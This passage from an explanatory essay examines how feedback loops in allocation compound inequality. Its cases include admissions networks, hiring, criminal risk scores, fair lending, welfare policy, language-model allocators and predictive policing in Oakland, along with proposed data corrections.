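The permanent gap depends entirely on the bonus, which is all or nothing in the model. A group with 541 high types gets the full bonus and a group with 539 gets none. A real network benefit would presumably be small when the lead is small, and the trailing group's successful members would help their own friends too.

If the bonus is instead proportional to the lead, then for α = 0.3 and p = 0.9 the same equations make parity stable unless each percentage point of lead brings a bonus of at least about 0.2 points. At that threshold, a five-point lead would raise the chances of every rejected member by one percentage point. Below it, small gaps still close on their own, though more slowly. The claim that *any* bonus creates a permanent gap therefore depends on the bonus jumping suddenly at zero lead. The weaker claim that a strong enough network benefit creates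 a permanent gap still holds.

The permanent lead does not always belong to the same group. The theorem holds the leading group fixed and describes averages. With a bonus of 0.01, the average gap is about 5 points, no bigger than the normal random swings in groups of 100, so the lead would often switch between groups.

Pokharel and colleagues support the bonus with research on job networks, including findings that Black Americans have less access to contacts who help people get hired and that US universities recruit professors mostly from a few elite departments. This is decent evidence that networks matter, but it doesn't establish the value of ε or whether it is above the level needed to keep a gap open. One mechanism they list is people's preference for hiring members of their own group. If the bonus comes from this preference, the employers are biased even though the college is not, and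 the inequality doesn't come from the loop alone.

### Employers that get better at judging familiar groups

A different mechanism needs no network. In *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, Baek and Makhdoumi study a firm that judges applicants more accurately if it has recently hired from their group, because past hires provide performance data and help interview the next applicants. This is a form of censored feedback in which old information also goes stale.

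Skill has the same bell-shaped distribution in every group, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The firm sees each applicant's skill plus a random error with variance σ². Because the firm knows its signal is unreliable, it divides the signal by 1 + σ² to get its best estimate, and it hires everyone whose estimate exceeds a bar τ. The bar is above the average applicant. A larger error pulls all the estimates towards the average, so fewer people clear the bar. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the fraction hired is

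q = 1 − Φ(τ√(1 + σ²))

and the error variance in the next round is 1/(Pq)^b, where P is the group's size and b controls how quickly experience improves the firm's judgement.

In their example of P = 12, τ = 1 and b = 1, the firm would hire 15.9 percent of applicants if it had perfect information. If it hired more than about 4.2 percent of the group last year, the rate settles at about 6.7 percent. If it hired fewer, it judges the next applicants less accurately, hires fewer again, and eventually hires none. Two groups with identical skills can therefore end up at 6.7 percent and zero because they started at 4.3 and 4.1 percent. For a slightly smaller group, with P = 11, hiring falls to zero from any starting rate, because even a year of high hiring doesn't provide enough data.

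No decision here is biased in the usual sense, since the firm makes the best estimate it can for every applicant. But inequality arises in the model only if the groups initially differ in size or in how accurately the firm can evaluate them, and only if the employer is selective. If the hiring bar were below the average, the same formula would make a poorly understood group *more* likely to be hired, since the firm would estimate its weak applicants to be closer to the average than they are.

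Baek and Makhdoumi also consider two groups competing for a fixed number of jobs at a firm. If jobs are scarce enough, the group with the lower initial hiring rate ends up with no jobs, or the smaller group does if the rates start equal. If jobs are plentiful and the groups are equal in size, a small initial gap closes completely. Scarcity plays the same role as in the college model, although the feedback here works through the employer's information rather than the candidates' abilities.

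Baek and Makhdoumi then replaced the formula for the error with a prediction program. In each of 100 rounds, the program scored 5,000 applicants on ten features, and the firm retrained it on the latest hires only. With a target hiring rate of 30 percent, every run ended either at zero or between 20.0 and 25.1 percent, depending largely on how much data the firm had at the start. They point out that this result relies on a common statistical technique that pulls estimates towards zero when data are scarce. A firm that used a different default for unfamiliar applicants might not stop hiring them. In another variant, the firm can learn about one group from its experience with others, which limits its error. If that limit is low enough, hiring no longer falls to zero.

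In this model, unlike in an urn with k above 1, a temporary intervention can have a permanent effect. Hiring the other group at a well-established group's rate for one round is enough to move it over the threshold for good, provided a favourable steady state exists for it. An intervention too small to move the group over the threshold stops working when it ends, however long it lasts. Baek and Makhdoumi offer this as one possible explanation for why Black enrolment fell at three-quarters of colleges after the US Supreme Court banned race-conscious admissions in 2023. The fall would look the same if colleges had never had trouble judging Black applicants and had simply stopped giving weight to race.

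How fast a firm forgets matters too. Komiyama and Noda, in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, also describe firms that avoid minority applicants because they have too little data on them. In models of that type, old data keep their value, so a firm learns as much from a hundred hires in one year as from one hire a year for a century. Baek and Makhdoumi's firm forgets, so one hire a year would achieve almost nothing.

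Economists disagree about how far employers' learning about workers closes gaps between groups. Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici (2023) say it is plausible to conjecture that equally productive groups end up with comparable lifetime earnings, because employers find out how good their workers are. But censored feedback can prevent that learning. In Lepage's (2020) model, wage discrimination persists in a competitive market even though groups are equally productive and employers start out unbiased. Kim and Loury (2018), in *Collective Reputation and the Dynamics of Statistical Discrimination*, argue that older, static models exaggerated how easily a change in expectations could suddenly end bad outcomes.

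### Risk scores that build on earlier scores

The third route involves allocating a burden instead of a benefit. US courts use risk scores to help decide who stays in jail before trial and how closely to supervise people on parole. The scores count previous convictions, so an early decision can affect every later one. Laufer (2020) models this in *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments* by giving each defendant a Pólya urn. The urn starts with one ball for "high risk" and one for "low risk", and each classification adds more balls of the same kind.

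How far defendants' long-run risks spread apart depends on how many balls each decision adds. If each decision adds a tenth of a ball, a first high-risk classification raises the chance of a second from 50 to 52 percent, and about 93 percent of defendants end up with a long-run risk between 30 and 70 percent. If each decision adds ten balls, a first high-risk classification raises the chance of a second from 50 to 92 percent, and about three-quarters of defendants end up with a long-run risk below 5 percent or above 95 percent. Laufer's simulations of 30 identical defendants over 15 assessments show the same contrast.

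This inequality is between individuals, not groups. Each defendant's luck is independent of everyone else's, so two large groups of such defendants would have the same average risk. Laufer also argues that a bias too small to detect in a single round of scoring can grow into a visible difference between groups. But a bias that affects only the first assessment won't grow on average, because the expected share in Pólya's urn stays constant.

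A bias that recurs at every assessment grows over time. Suppose scorers add one percentage point to one group's chance of a high-risk classification each time, and each decision adds ten balls. By the eleventh assessment, the gap is about 3.7 points. An auditor using the usual statistical standards would need about 39,000 people per group to detect the original one-point bias, but only about 2,900 to detect the later gap. Laufer is therefore right that one-off validation tests can miss something important, although the growth in this case is gradual.

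Two sources bear on which version of the urn is closer to real courts. Columbia Public Health's *What Do Criminal Justice Risk Assessments Actually Assess?* reports that after each arrest or conviction, adolescents had more antisocial attitudes, behaviour and peers, all of which later assessments measure. Laufer's unpublished draft *Beyond Validity* (2021) analysed 6,215 cases of adbult defendants in Philadelphia, where judges did not use algorithms for sentencing. Among defendants with similar risk scores and charges, each extra day of sentence was associated with 0.13 more days of later sentences, counted until two years after release. For defendants convicted only of the same drug offence, the figure was 0.09.

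Judges may have known things that the court records left out, such as juvenile offences, so part of this link may not be feedback. Among the other studies Laufer reviews, some found little or no effect of imprisonment on later offending, but one that used the random assignment of judges in Michigan found that a prison sentence raised the probability of another by 18 to 19 percent. Even if the Philadelphia estimate reflects only feedback, it implies a weak loop. If each later day had the same effect in turn, one extra day would lead to about 0.15 further days in total.

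## The view that concentrating resources on past performers is worth the inequality

Even a strong feedback loop may be worth tolerating if it sends a scarce resource to the people who use it best. Suppose one group of researchers succeeded in 8 of its last 10 projects and another in 4 of 10. Someone who initially thought every success rate equally likely, and who knew only these results, should expect the first group to succeed 75 percent of the time and the second 42 percent. A hundred grants to the stronger group would produce about 75 successes, and an equal split about 58. If the successes are vaccines or hardier crops, both groups lose some benefit when an equal split produces 17 fewer of them. Defenders of concentration can add that if the weaker group needs help, producing more and sharing the proceeds is better than splitting the grants equally.

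This argument supports judging applicants by their past results, whereas the foundation judged them by their past awards. Even a good record of results shows only that someone uses the resource well, not how much the next unit would add. A famous laboratory might have found the money elsewhere, and in Pokharel and colleagues' college example, weaker candidates gain more from a place than stronger ones. Grant review offers some evidence on how well a record predicts the next project's success.

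Concentrating resources on past performers is efficient only under certain conditions. *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility* (2021) discusses work by the economist Steven Durlauf, who compared merit-based admission to public universities with affirmative action and judged both by the average skills of the next generation. Merit-based admission can be the efficient policy, but so can affirmative action, for example if a diverse student body improves everyone's education.

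### The price of fairness in a single round

The price of fairness is the fraction of the best attainable output that an allocator loses by meeting a fairness requirement. In the grant example, an equal split loses 17 of 75 successes, or 22 percent. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) extend an earlier one-step lending model to many rounds and ask how high this price can get.

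Each borrower has a score x and repays with probability p(x), which rises with the score. The lender earns U⁺ from a repayment, and a default brings a negative amount U⁻. The borrower's score also changes, by C⁺ after a repayment and by a negative amount C⁻ after a default. For a borrower who gets a loan:

- expected profit = p(x) × U⁺ + (1 − p(x)) × U⁻
- expected change in score = p(x) × C⁺ + (1 − p(x)) × C⁻

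People who get no loan keep their score and bring the lender nothing. The signs of the two expectations define four categories of candidate:

| Category | Expected profit | Expected change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Profitable and improving | Gain | Rises |
| Extractive | Gain | Falls |
| Investment | Loss | Rises |
| Unprofitable and degrading | Loss | Falls |

Jabbari and Wang assume that a loan needs a higher chance of repayment to be profitable than to help the borrower's score. This rules out the extractive category, in which a lender profits from borrowers whose scores it is lowering. A lender that cares only about this round's profit then lends only to candidates who are both profitable and improving.

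Their fairness requirement allows the average scores of the two groups to differ by at most α after the round, but doesn't directly restrict how loans are divided between them. They prove that the price of fairness can come arbitrarily close to 100 percent as α approaches zero, even when the groups have almost the same distribution of scores.

A small example follows from their proof. Two groups have 10,000 members each, and in both groups 9,900 people would almost certainly default. The other 100 members of group A are certain to repay. The other 100 members of group B have only slightly lower scores but repay 52 percent of the time. A repayment earns the lender 1 and a default costs it 1.1, so loans to these members of group B roughly break even. A borrower's score rises by 1 point after a repayment and falls by 1 point after a default. The lender's best policy earns 100, all of it from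 group A.

Those loans raise group A's scores by 100 points in total, while lending to all 100 candidates in group B raises its total by about 5 points. To keep the averages equal, the lender can serve only about five people in group A. Its profit drops from 100 to 5, or by 95 percent. If a default costs 1.01 instead of 1.1, profit drops by 99.5 percent.

This supports concentration less strongly than it seems to, because the loss comes from an unusual requirement. The lender meets it by refusing 95 people who would certainly have repaid, which does nothing for group B. Lending to all 200 candidates would satisfy both demographic parity and equality of opportunity and still earn 100, so neither would cost the lender anything here. The loss also depends on allowing almost no difference between the averages. If they could differ by a hundredth of a point, the lender could lend to everyone in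 group A who would repay.

Mouzannar and colleagues prove that the long-run effect on productivity also depends on how the allocator equalises the groups. If it lowers the advantaged group's selection rate, the resulting population is no more productive than it would be under an unconstrained allocator, and may be less so. If it instead raises the disadvantaged group's selection rate, and this leads to equality, the population is at least as productive and may be more so. The theorem compares only the final populations and leaves out any losses along the way.

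Jabbari and Wang also measured the one-round price using the distributions of FICO credit scores, the most common kind in the United States, among White and Black borrowers. The price fell to zero only at a wider permitted gap than in their synthetic data. Only the scores were real data, and Jabbari and Wang assumed that the chance of repayment rises in a straight line from 0 at the lowest score to 1 at the highest.

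### Why a longer horizon changes the answer

Over many rounds, a lender can profit from lending at a loss because the borrower's score improves. In Jabbari and Wang's main synthetic example, scores run from 0 to 100 and equal the percentage chance of repayment. A repayment earns the lender 2 and raises the score by 2 points, while a default costs the lender 14 and lowers the score by 2 points. (Their appendix prints the two losses in the opposite order, but that order violates the assumption they say every example satisfies.) On average, loans are therefore profitable above a score of 87.5 and improve the borrower's score above 50, so borrowers between those scores are candidates for lending at a loss.

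Take a typical member of group B, who starts at 70. On the average path, the distance above 50 grows by 4 percent per loan:

| Loan number | Score before the loan | Expected profit on the loan | Total profit so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | −2.8 | −3 |
| 10 | 78 | −1.4 | −22 |
| 17 | 87 | 0.0 | −26 |
| 25 | 100 | 2.0 | −17 |
| 34 | 100 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.0 | 133 |

A lender that plans for only one round never makes the first loan, while one that plans for 100 rounds earns 133 from the same person. The initial loss is fixed and the later profit continues every round, so the loss becomes negligible relative to total profit as the horizon lengthens. Jabbari and Wang call the reward for waiting a "patience premium", which depends on valuing distant profits almost as highly as immediate ones. In this example, a lender that discounts future profits by more than about 4 percent per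 round would be right to refuse the loan, even with an infinite horizon.

The gap between the groups closes because scores have a maximum. A typical member of group A starts at 90 and reaches 100 after about six loans. The gap widens from 20 points to about 25 in that time, then shrinks to zero as the member of group B catches up. Under the short-sighted policy, the gap would stay at 30. Credit scores do have a maximum, but wealth and scientific reputation don't, so in those cases the leader could keep pulling ahead.

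Jabbari and Wang simulated a million borrowers over 100 rounds under four policies. The investment policy, which lends to everyone whose score is expected to rise, reduced the gap and earned more in total than any of the other three, which were a short-sighted policy and two that restricted the gap in every round. They tested this long-run claim only on synthetic scores, not on the real credit data.

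The proofs cover narrower cases than the simulation. In one, the lender permanently excludes anyone who defaults once, which is itself a harsh rich-get-richer rule. The theorem also requires failure to be very rare among the people worth serving, which leaves little room for risky investments. If nobody in that pool fails more than 1 percent of the time, a loan can lose money on average only if a default costs at least 99 times what a repayment earns.

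According to the same theorem, the gap between the groups shrinks, but the proof works only if both groups have the same fraction of members worth serving. Suppose 80 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B score 60, and the others score 20 and never get a loan. The averages are 52 and 40. Once everyone who gets loans reaches 100, the averages are 84 and 60, and the gap has doubled from 12 to 24. The proof leaves out this difference because it calculates the final gap only from the people the lender never serves. The paper's other long-run theorem avoids the problem by assuming that a loan improves every borrower's expected score, so nobody is left out. In that theorem, the lender can also make several loans to each person before updating the score, which averages out bad luck.

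A more basic limitation is that this lender never runs out of money. It can invest in group B without taking anything from group A, whereas a foundation with 100 fellowships can give more to one group only by giving fewer to the other. Jabbari and Wang acknowledge that they leave out limits such as the number of college places. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that fairness is unprofitable than against the claim that a scarce resource should go to its best users.

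In other simulations, fairness still reduced output in the long run. In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023), the policy that maximised immediate output and ignored fairness accumulated the most output under every set of dynamics. A policy designed for long-term fairness accumulated less, but its total was still positive and it produced very little unfairness. Policies that imposed fairness in the short term made cumulative losses.

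### Helping the worst-off or whoever gains most

Wu, Abebe and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics*, do include scarcity. In each round, a planner can help M out of N people. Each person has a welfare level U, such as income, which changes on average by

- +f(U) if the planner helps them
- −g(U) if the planner does not.

Helping someone therefore makes a difference of f(U) + g(U), the gain plus the avoided loss. Wu and colleagues call a policy utilitarian if it helps the people for whom this difference is greatest, and Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, if it helps the people with the lowest welfare. They also study a simpler utilitarian policy that helps those with the highest welfare. An earlier paper on industrial management called this policy "staying with a winner".

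They build the Matthew effect into both functions. Better-off people gain at least as much from help, so f never falls as welfare rises. They also lose no more when they get no help, so g never rises. The functions have the same upper and lower limits for everyone. Finally, the planner must have enough resources to keep everyone above zero, which Wu and colleagues call the survival condition. With the same limits for everyone, it simplifies to

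M × f_min > (N − M) × g_max.

Even if help has its smallest effect and neglect does its greatest damage, the people the planner helps gain more in total than the others lose.

Under these assumptions, they prove that average welfare eventually grows at the following rates per round:

- helping the worst-off: (M/N) × f_max − (1 − M/N) × g_min
- helping whoever gains most: (M/N) × f_max − (1 − M/N) × g_max

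Suppose a planner can help two of ten households per round, and two of the ten start out rich. A poor household gains 5 with help and loses 1 without it, while a rich one gains 8 with help and loses 0.25 without it. The survival condition holds because, at the poor households' rates, two helped households gain 10 in total, which is more than the 8 that eight unhelped households lose.

| Policy | Average change in the first round | Average change per round in the long run |
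|---|---|---|
| Help the worst-off | +0.35 | +1.40 |
| Help whoever gains most | +0.80 | +0.80 |

Growth in the first round more than doubles if the help goes to the rich households, but the other eight stay poor and keep losing 1 each. Helping the worst-off gradually makes all ten rich. From then on, help is worth 8 to any household that gets it, and those that don't get it lose only 0.25.

The result reverses when resources are too scarce for any policy to keep every household from ruin. Suppose the planner can help only one of ten households per round, and a neglected household loses 1 if it is rich and 2 if it is poor. If the planner always helps the worst-off, all ten decline together, losing an average of 1.3 per round. If the planner keeps helping the same rich household, that household keeps growing and the average loss is only 1.0. Wu and colleagues prove that whenever this "ruin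 condition" holds, the utilitarian policy does at least as well as helping the worst-off. This may be the best argument for concentration, and it follows the same logic as medical triage.

The advantage of helping the worst-off comes entirely from g, the loss people suffer when they go without help. When Wu and colleagues simulated other combinations, the two approaches tied whenever rich and poor lost the same amount from neglect, even if the rich gained more from help. When the rich lost more from neglect, the utilitarian policies did better. Whether to concentrate or spread resources in the long run therefore depends on whether poorer people fall further behind when nobody helps them. Neither bigger returns for past winners nor the existence of poor people is enough to decide it. Choosing people at random does as well as helping the worst-off in the long run, though it takes longer, which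 suggests that most of the benefit comes from not neglecting anyone permanently.

Many defenders of concentration have a good objection to the assumption that everyone has the same limits. They deny that everyone could use the resource as well as today's best performers if given enough help. When Wu and colleagues simulated people with different limits, helping the worst-off still tended to work better in the long run, but only when the differences were moderate.

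The survival condition is also hard to meet. Wu and colleagues took starting incomes from a US Census Bureau survey and simulated 206 people, helping one in each round. With that many people, the condition requires one act of help to be worth more than 205 times the most a neglected person can lose. The researchers generated the functions f and g themselves, so the survey is not evidence that real programmes come close to meeting the condition. In the simulation, the utilitarian policies led for a few hundred rounds, which would be decades if a round were a month.

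The theorem also does not count against maximising total welfare as a goal, because its utilitarian planner looks only one round ahead. A planner with the same goal who looked further ahead would help the worst-off whenever the theorem's conditions hold, in order to increase output.

Wu and colleagues cite Austria as having moved towards helping those with the most to gain. Its employment service introduced a system that predicted each job-seeker's chance of finding work and gave the most support to people with middling chances. This differs from rewarding past performers, since the people with the best prospects presumably needed less help.

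### How language models allocate

Some employers already use language models to screen applicants, and researchers have begun to test how such models divide resources. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models assign questions to 12 smaller language models. Each of the 63 runs contained 50 questions on mathematics or general knowledge. The same recipients tended to do best throughout a run. Each question counted as a work opportunity, so inequality meant an uneven distribution of questions. The return was the number of correct answers divided by the cost of the answers, which depended on their length.

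| Allocator | Gini coefficient | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: pick among those with the highest return so far | 0.75 | 122.2 |
| Rule: pick whoever has had the fewest questions | 0.04 | 38.9 |
| Rule: pick at random | 0.18 | 33.8 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (highest return of the 20) | 0.55 | 69.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.51 | 68.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (best combined score) | 0.41 | 53.9 |
| Kimi-K2 (most equal of the 20) | 0.36 | 47.6 |
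| GPT-5-High (least equal of the 20) | 0.59 | 44.3 |

The simple rules illustrate the case for concentration, since the equalising rule returned 68 percent less than the efficiency-seeking rule. The Gini coefficient is 0.75 when 3 of the 12 recipients share all the questions equally.

The language models allocated questions far more unequally than the random rule, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.50, but their average return was only 54, less than half of the efficiency-seeking rule's. GPT-5-High distributed the questions about as unequally as if it had used only five recipients, and its return was barely above the equalising rule's. Shi and colleagues multiply the return by one minus the Gini coefficient to get a combined score. Random assignment scored higher than 15 of the 20 models, and the equalising and efficiency-seeking rules both scored higher than all 20.

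This is partly because some models relied on reputation. At the start, Shi and colleagues told the allocators each recipient's rating on a public leaderboard, and several of the strongest general-purpose models followed these ratings more closely than the recipients' actual results. But the comparison with the simple rules is not quite even, because the models saw only the three most recent turns, while the efficiency-seeking rule used each recipient's full record.

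Prompts changed the allocations considerably. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to a one-sentence explanation, its Gini coefficient rose from 0.41 to 0.55 and its return increased. They also tried four kinds of persuasion on ten of the models. Promising rewards for equality or threatening penalties for inequality lowered the Gini coefficient by 0.08 on average and the return by 6 to 7 points. Appeals to social norms or to fairness as a value had less than half that effect on inequality. Claude Sonnet 4 reacted most strongly to threats, which lowered its Gini coefficient from 0.51 to 0.28 and its return from 69 to 51.

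The benchmark measures concentration but not compounding, because Shi and colleagues computed all the recipients' answers in advance. No recipient could improve by getting more work or get worse by getting less. Under those conditions, concentration causes no long-run harm of the kind that Wu and colleagues describe.

Newer models have since replaced those 20, and the tests published in 2026 use different tasks. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to divide $10,000 among people requesting help with rent, medical bills or education. When the requests differed only in names that suggested race or gender, the median model split the money equally every time. When Lukk also varied the people's circumstances, which made the comparison less obvious, equal splits fell to 2 percent of cases for race, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

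The cause of the need mattered much more. People whose hardship had an outside cause received $469 more on average than people whose own choices had caused it. Those with a stigmatised cause such as alcoholism received $795 more if they were doing something about it. These were one-off decisions about need, with no record of past performance, so they don't show whether the newer models would still favour past winners.

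Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, put models in the position of a recipient. Each model judged ten separate divisions of treasure among four pirates, and no answer affected the next share. People said their share was acceptable 73 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6-Terra did so 30 percent of the time. The experiment did not test models as allocators, and a model with high standards as a recipient may not apply them when it allocates.

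*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with real feedback between rounds, in which the scarce resource was attention. The researchers tested 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Hundreds of copies of a model took turns choosing four of 48 unfamiliar songs, reading their lyrics and deciding which to recommend. In some runs, each copy saw how many recommendations every song had already received. The researchers did eight of these runs, each starting from zero recommendations, and compared them with a run in which the copies saw no counts.

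Showing the counts in a ranked list increased inequality between songs for all 13 models, and different songs became popular in different runs. The choices of the first 30 copies predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the run without counts did. This weakens the argument that a record is evidence, because a record that influences later choices partly reflects early luck. In a similar experiment with people, popularity moved closer to the songs' independent appeal in the second half of 15 out of 16 runs. This did not happen consistently with the language models. The comparison is only approximate because the two experiments differed in several ways, including that the people heard the music. Models with higher scores on general benchmarks were less influenced by the counts, but they did not reliably correct early errors either.

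## The view that the loop is a data error, tested on predictive policing

Some researchers think much rich-get-richer feedback is a data error, like the song counts that partly reflected early luck. If they are right, an allocator can stop the escalation by correcting the data, without quotas or set-asides.

Police patrols are a much-studied example of censored feedback. The department uses the crimes that officers record to decide where to patrol next, and drug dealing in an area nobody patrols goes unrecorded unless a resident reports it.

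### What "unfair" means for patrols

Unlike a fellowship, which is good for the person who gets it, a patrol can help or harm the people in an area. It can deter a robbery, but it can also lead to stops, searches and arrests for offences that go unnoticed elsewhere. An area can therefore have too many patrols as well as too few, and an equal split is not an obvious standard of fairness.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) use a proportional standard, so an area with 30 percent of the crime should get 30 percent of the police. In *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018) prefer a version of equality of opportunity, under which two people who commit the same crime in different districts should be equally likely to be arrested.

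The two standards can conflict. Suppose one district has four crimes every day, and another has two on half of its days and six on the other half. Both average four, so the proportional standard gives them the same number of officers. If each district gets four officers and each officer can catch one offender a day, the police catch every offender in the first district. In the second, they catch every offender on quiet days but only four out of six on busy ones, for an average daily catch rate of 83 percent. Neither standard restricts what the police do to people who have committed no crime, which is a large part of the burden.

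### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested an algorithm published by PredPol, a US company that sold crime forecasts to police departments. The algorithm divides a city into squares and treats crimes like earthquakes, which make aftershocks nearby more likely. The predicted crime rate in a square is

μ + the sum, over past crimes there, of θω × e^(−ωt)

where μ is the square's background rate and t is the time since each crime. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is how quickly the effect fades.

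Lum and Isaac needed an estimate of drug use that did not come from the police, so they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics. They found that the rate of drug use was roughly the same across the city. But in the police data, two clusters of neighbourhoods with mostly non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. When Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011, it targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

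Feedback isn't needed to explain that result, since the algorithm was copying a lopsided record. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac raised recorded crime by 20 percent wherever the algorithm sent patrols and fed the extra crimes back into it. The gap between the predicted rate in the targeted squares and the rate elsewhere then kept widening. The 20 percent was an assumption, so the simulation shows the direction of the feedback but not how fast it would happen in a real city. The Markup (2021) also pointed out that the study did not involve actual predictions.

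PredPol replied in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it did not predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights research group where she and Isaac had worked on the problem, Lum argued that every kind of police data reflects uneven attention or uneven reporting. She added that the loop would make even a representative record unrepresentative.

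A 2022 study by Chapman and colleagues gives some support to her second point. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 2022 study, PredPol's algorithm produced clearer hot spots within 48 simulated days even when the crimes were scattered at random. No hot spots formed once the researchers removed the feedback. Semsar and colleagues note that only the ten top-ranked areas got police, so the shortage of officers may explain part of the result.

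### An urn with unequal yields

Ensign and colleagues modelled the problem as an urn. One officer covers areas A and B, and the urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. Each day the officer visits one area, chosen with probability equal to its share of the balls, and adds a ball of that area's colour if they find a crime there. The chance of finding one is λA in area A and λB in area B.

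If the two rates are equal, the visits that find something are draws from the standard Pólya urn, and the rest leave the urn unchanged. The final split is therefore random, even though the areas are identical.

If the rates differ and A's share is x, the chance that the next record comes from A is

xλA / (xλA + (1 − x)λB).

When λA is the smaller rate, this is below x for every x between 0 and 1. A's share therefore keeps falling, and the only stable fixed point is zero. With rates of 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, B eventually gets all the patrols, although a proportional split would give it 52 percent. B's higher rate affects the count in two ways, because each visit there finds more crime and the officer then visits more often.

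This can be very slow. On the average path, the ratio of B's records to A's doubles only after B's records have grown about 2,000-fold. If each area starts with 100 records and the officer makes one visit a day, that takes almost 8,000 years. A department with rates this similar would probably see the random drift of the ordinary Pólya urn long before the runaway.

The loop is faster when the underlying rates are further apart or old records lose their weight. Ensign and colleagues took the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug crime, which had 609 and 379 incidents, and used Lum and Isaac's data to estimate the underlying rates at 3.69 and 2.82 a day. On those rates, the first area should get 56.7 percent of the patrols. In simulations of the urn over 1,000 days, in which each record had a 1 percent chance of disappearing every day, that area's share moved towards 100 percent.

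They report similar results when records never disappear, but the average path suggests the loop is then much slower. The first area's share rises from 62 percent to about 70 percent in 1,000 days, compared with over 90 percent when old records disappear. PredPol's algorithm is designed to give recent crimes more weight, so older records count for less.

Records can be far from the truth before any simulation starts. A third Oakland area had 7 recorded incidents and the top area had 609, or 87 times as many. The top area's estimated rate was only 1.6 times as high, at 3.69 compared with 2.36.

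### What residents' reports change

So far the only records have come from patrols, but residents can also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. Their reports work like a set-aside because they give every area some new records each round.

Suppose reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight and both reflect the true rates. In the comparison of the top two Oakland areas, the first area's new records are proportional to 3.69 × (1 + x), where the 1 stands for reports and the x for discoveries. The second area's are proportional to 2.82 × (2 − x). The share settles where x equals the first area's fraction of new records, which gives

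0.87x² + 5.64x − 3.69 = 0

and x = 0.599. The first area ends up with about 60 percent of the patrols instead of 56.7 percent. The same equation with other weights gives these results:

| Weight on residents' reports | First area's final share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 25% | 66% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 56.7% (correct) |

Even a small weight on reports prevents the runaway, and at equal weights the remaining error is about 3 percentage points. Ensign and colleagues correctly emphasise that reports don't remove the error, but for a department that relies mostly on calls from the public, the model predicts a modest distortion rather than a monopoly. This prediction assumes that residents in both areas report crime equally often.

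### Throwing away records to correct the rest

In the repair that Ensign and colleagues propose, the department draws a second ball from the urn after the officer finds a crime, and keeps the record only if the two balls have different colours. If area A gets 90 percent of the patrols, the department discards 90 percent of the crimes that officers find there and 10 percent of those they find in B.

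The chance of adding a record from A is now x × λA × (1 − x), and the chance for B is (1 − x) × λB × x. The factor x(1 − x) appears in both, so new records arrive in the ratio λA to λB regardless of the current allocation. In the Oakland example, 56.7 percent of new records come from the first area whether it has 10 or 90 percent of the patrols, and its share of the urn converges to the same figure.

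A department that doesn't want to discard data can weight each record by one divided by the area's patrol rate. Survey statisticians have long used this method, known as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, for samples in which some people are more likely to be picked than others. Either version becomes unreliable when patrols are very uneven. At a 99 to 1 split, one recorded crime in the neglected area counts as much as 99 in the other, and an area with no patrols has no records to weight.

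Residents' reports don't need this correction, because they don't depend on where the officer went. Ensign and colleagues also give extra weight to reports from the area the officer didn't visit. In their model, filtering only the discovered crimes is enough without this weighting, because both kinds of record then arrive in proportion to the true rates.

"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" tests the filter on PredPol's algorithm without changing the algorithm itself. Each day, the algorithm trained on the previous 180 days of incidents, and the patrol went to one of two areas, chosen at random in proportion to the predictions. Each of the 300 runs simulated a year. Without the filter, the predictions fluctuated wildly between runs and didn't settle at the correct rates. The filter kept them around the correct rates, though still with a lot of noise.

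### Estimating the crimes nobody saw

Elzayn and colleagues keep every record and model the censoring directly. If a district has c crimes on a given day and v officers, each of whom can catch one offender, the department sees whichever number is smaller. If it sees fewer than v crimes, it knows the true number. Otherwise it knows only that there were at least v.

They first prove that if crime could follow any pattern, a department that wanted to guarantee very strict fairness would at some point have to send each district, in turn, at least half as many officers as the district has people. Any smaller deployment could miss rare days with an enormous amount of crime, and those days affect an offender's average chance of arrest.

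The problem becomes manageable if daily crime follows a known type of distribution. Elzayn and colleagues use the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events occurring at a constant average rate. If one officer patrols a district and makes no arrest on 13.5 percent of days, the department can infer an average of two crimes a day, because a Poisson distribution with that average has the same share of days without crime. The department can make this inference even though it never records more than one crime a day.

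Their algorithm re-estimates every district's average after each round and chooses the best allocation that would be fair if the estimates were correct. If that allocation would leave a district with no officers, the algorithm repeats the previous one, so it keeps learning about every district. They prove that it converges to the best fair allocation. In a test on crimes reported to the Philadelphia police between 2006 and 2016, it converged quickly, and the Poisson assumption fitted the data well.

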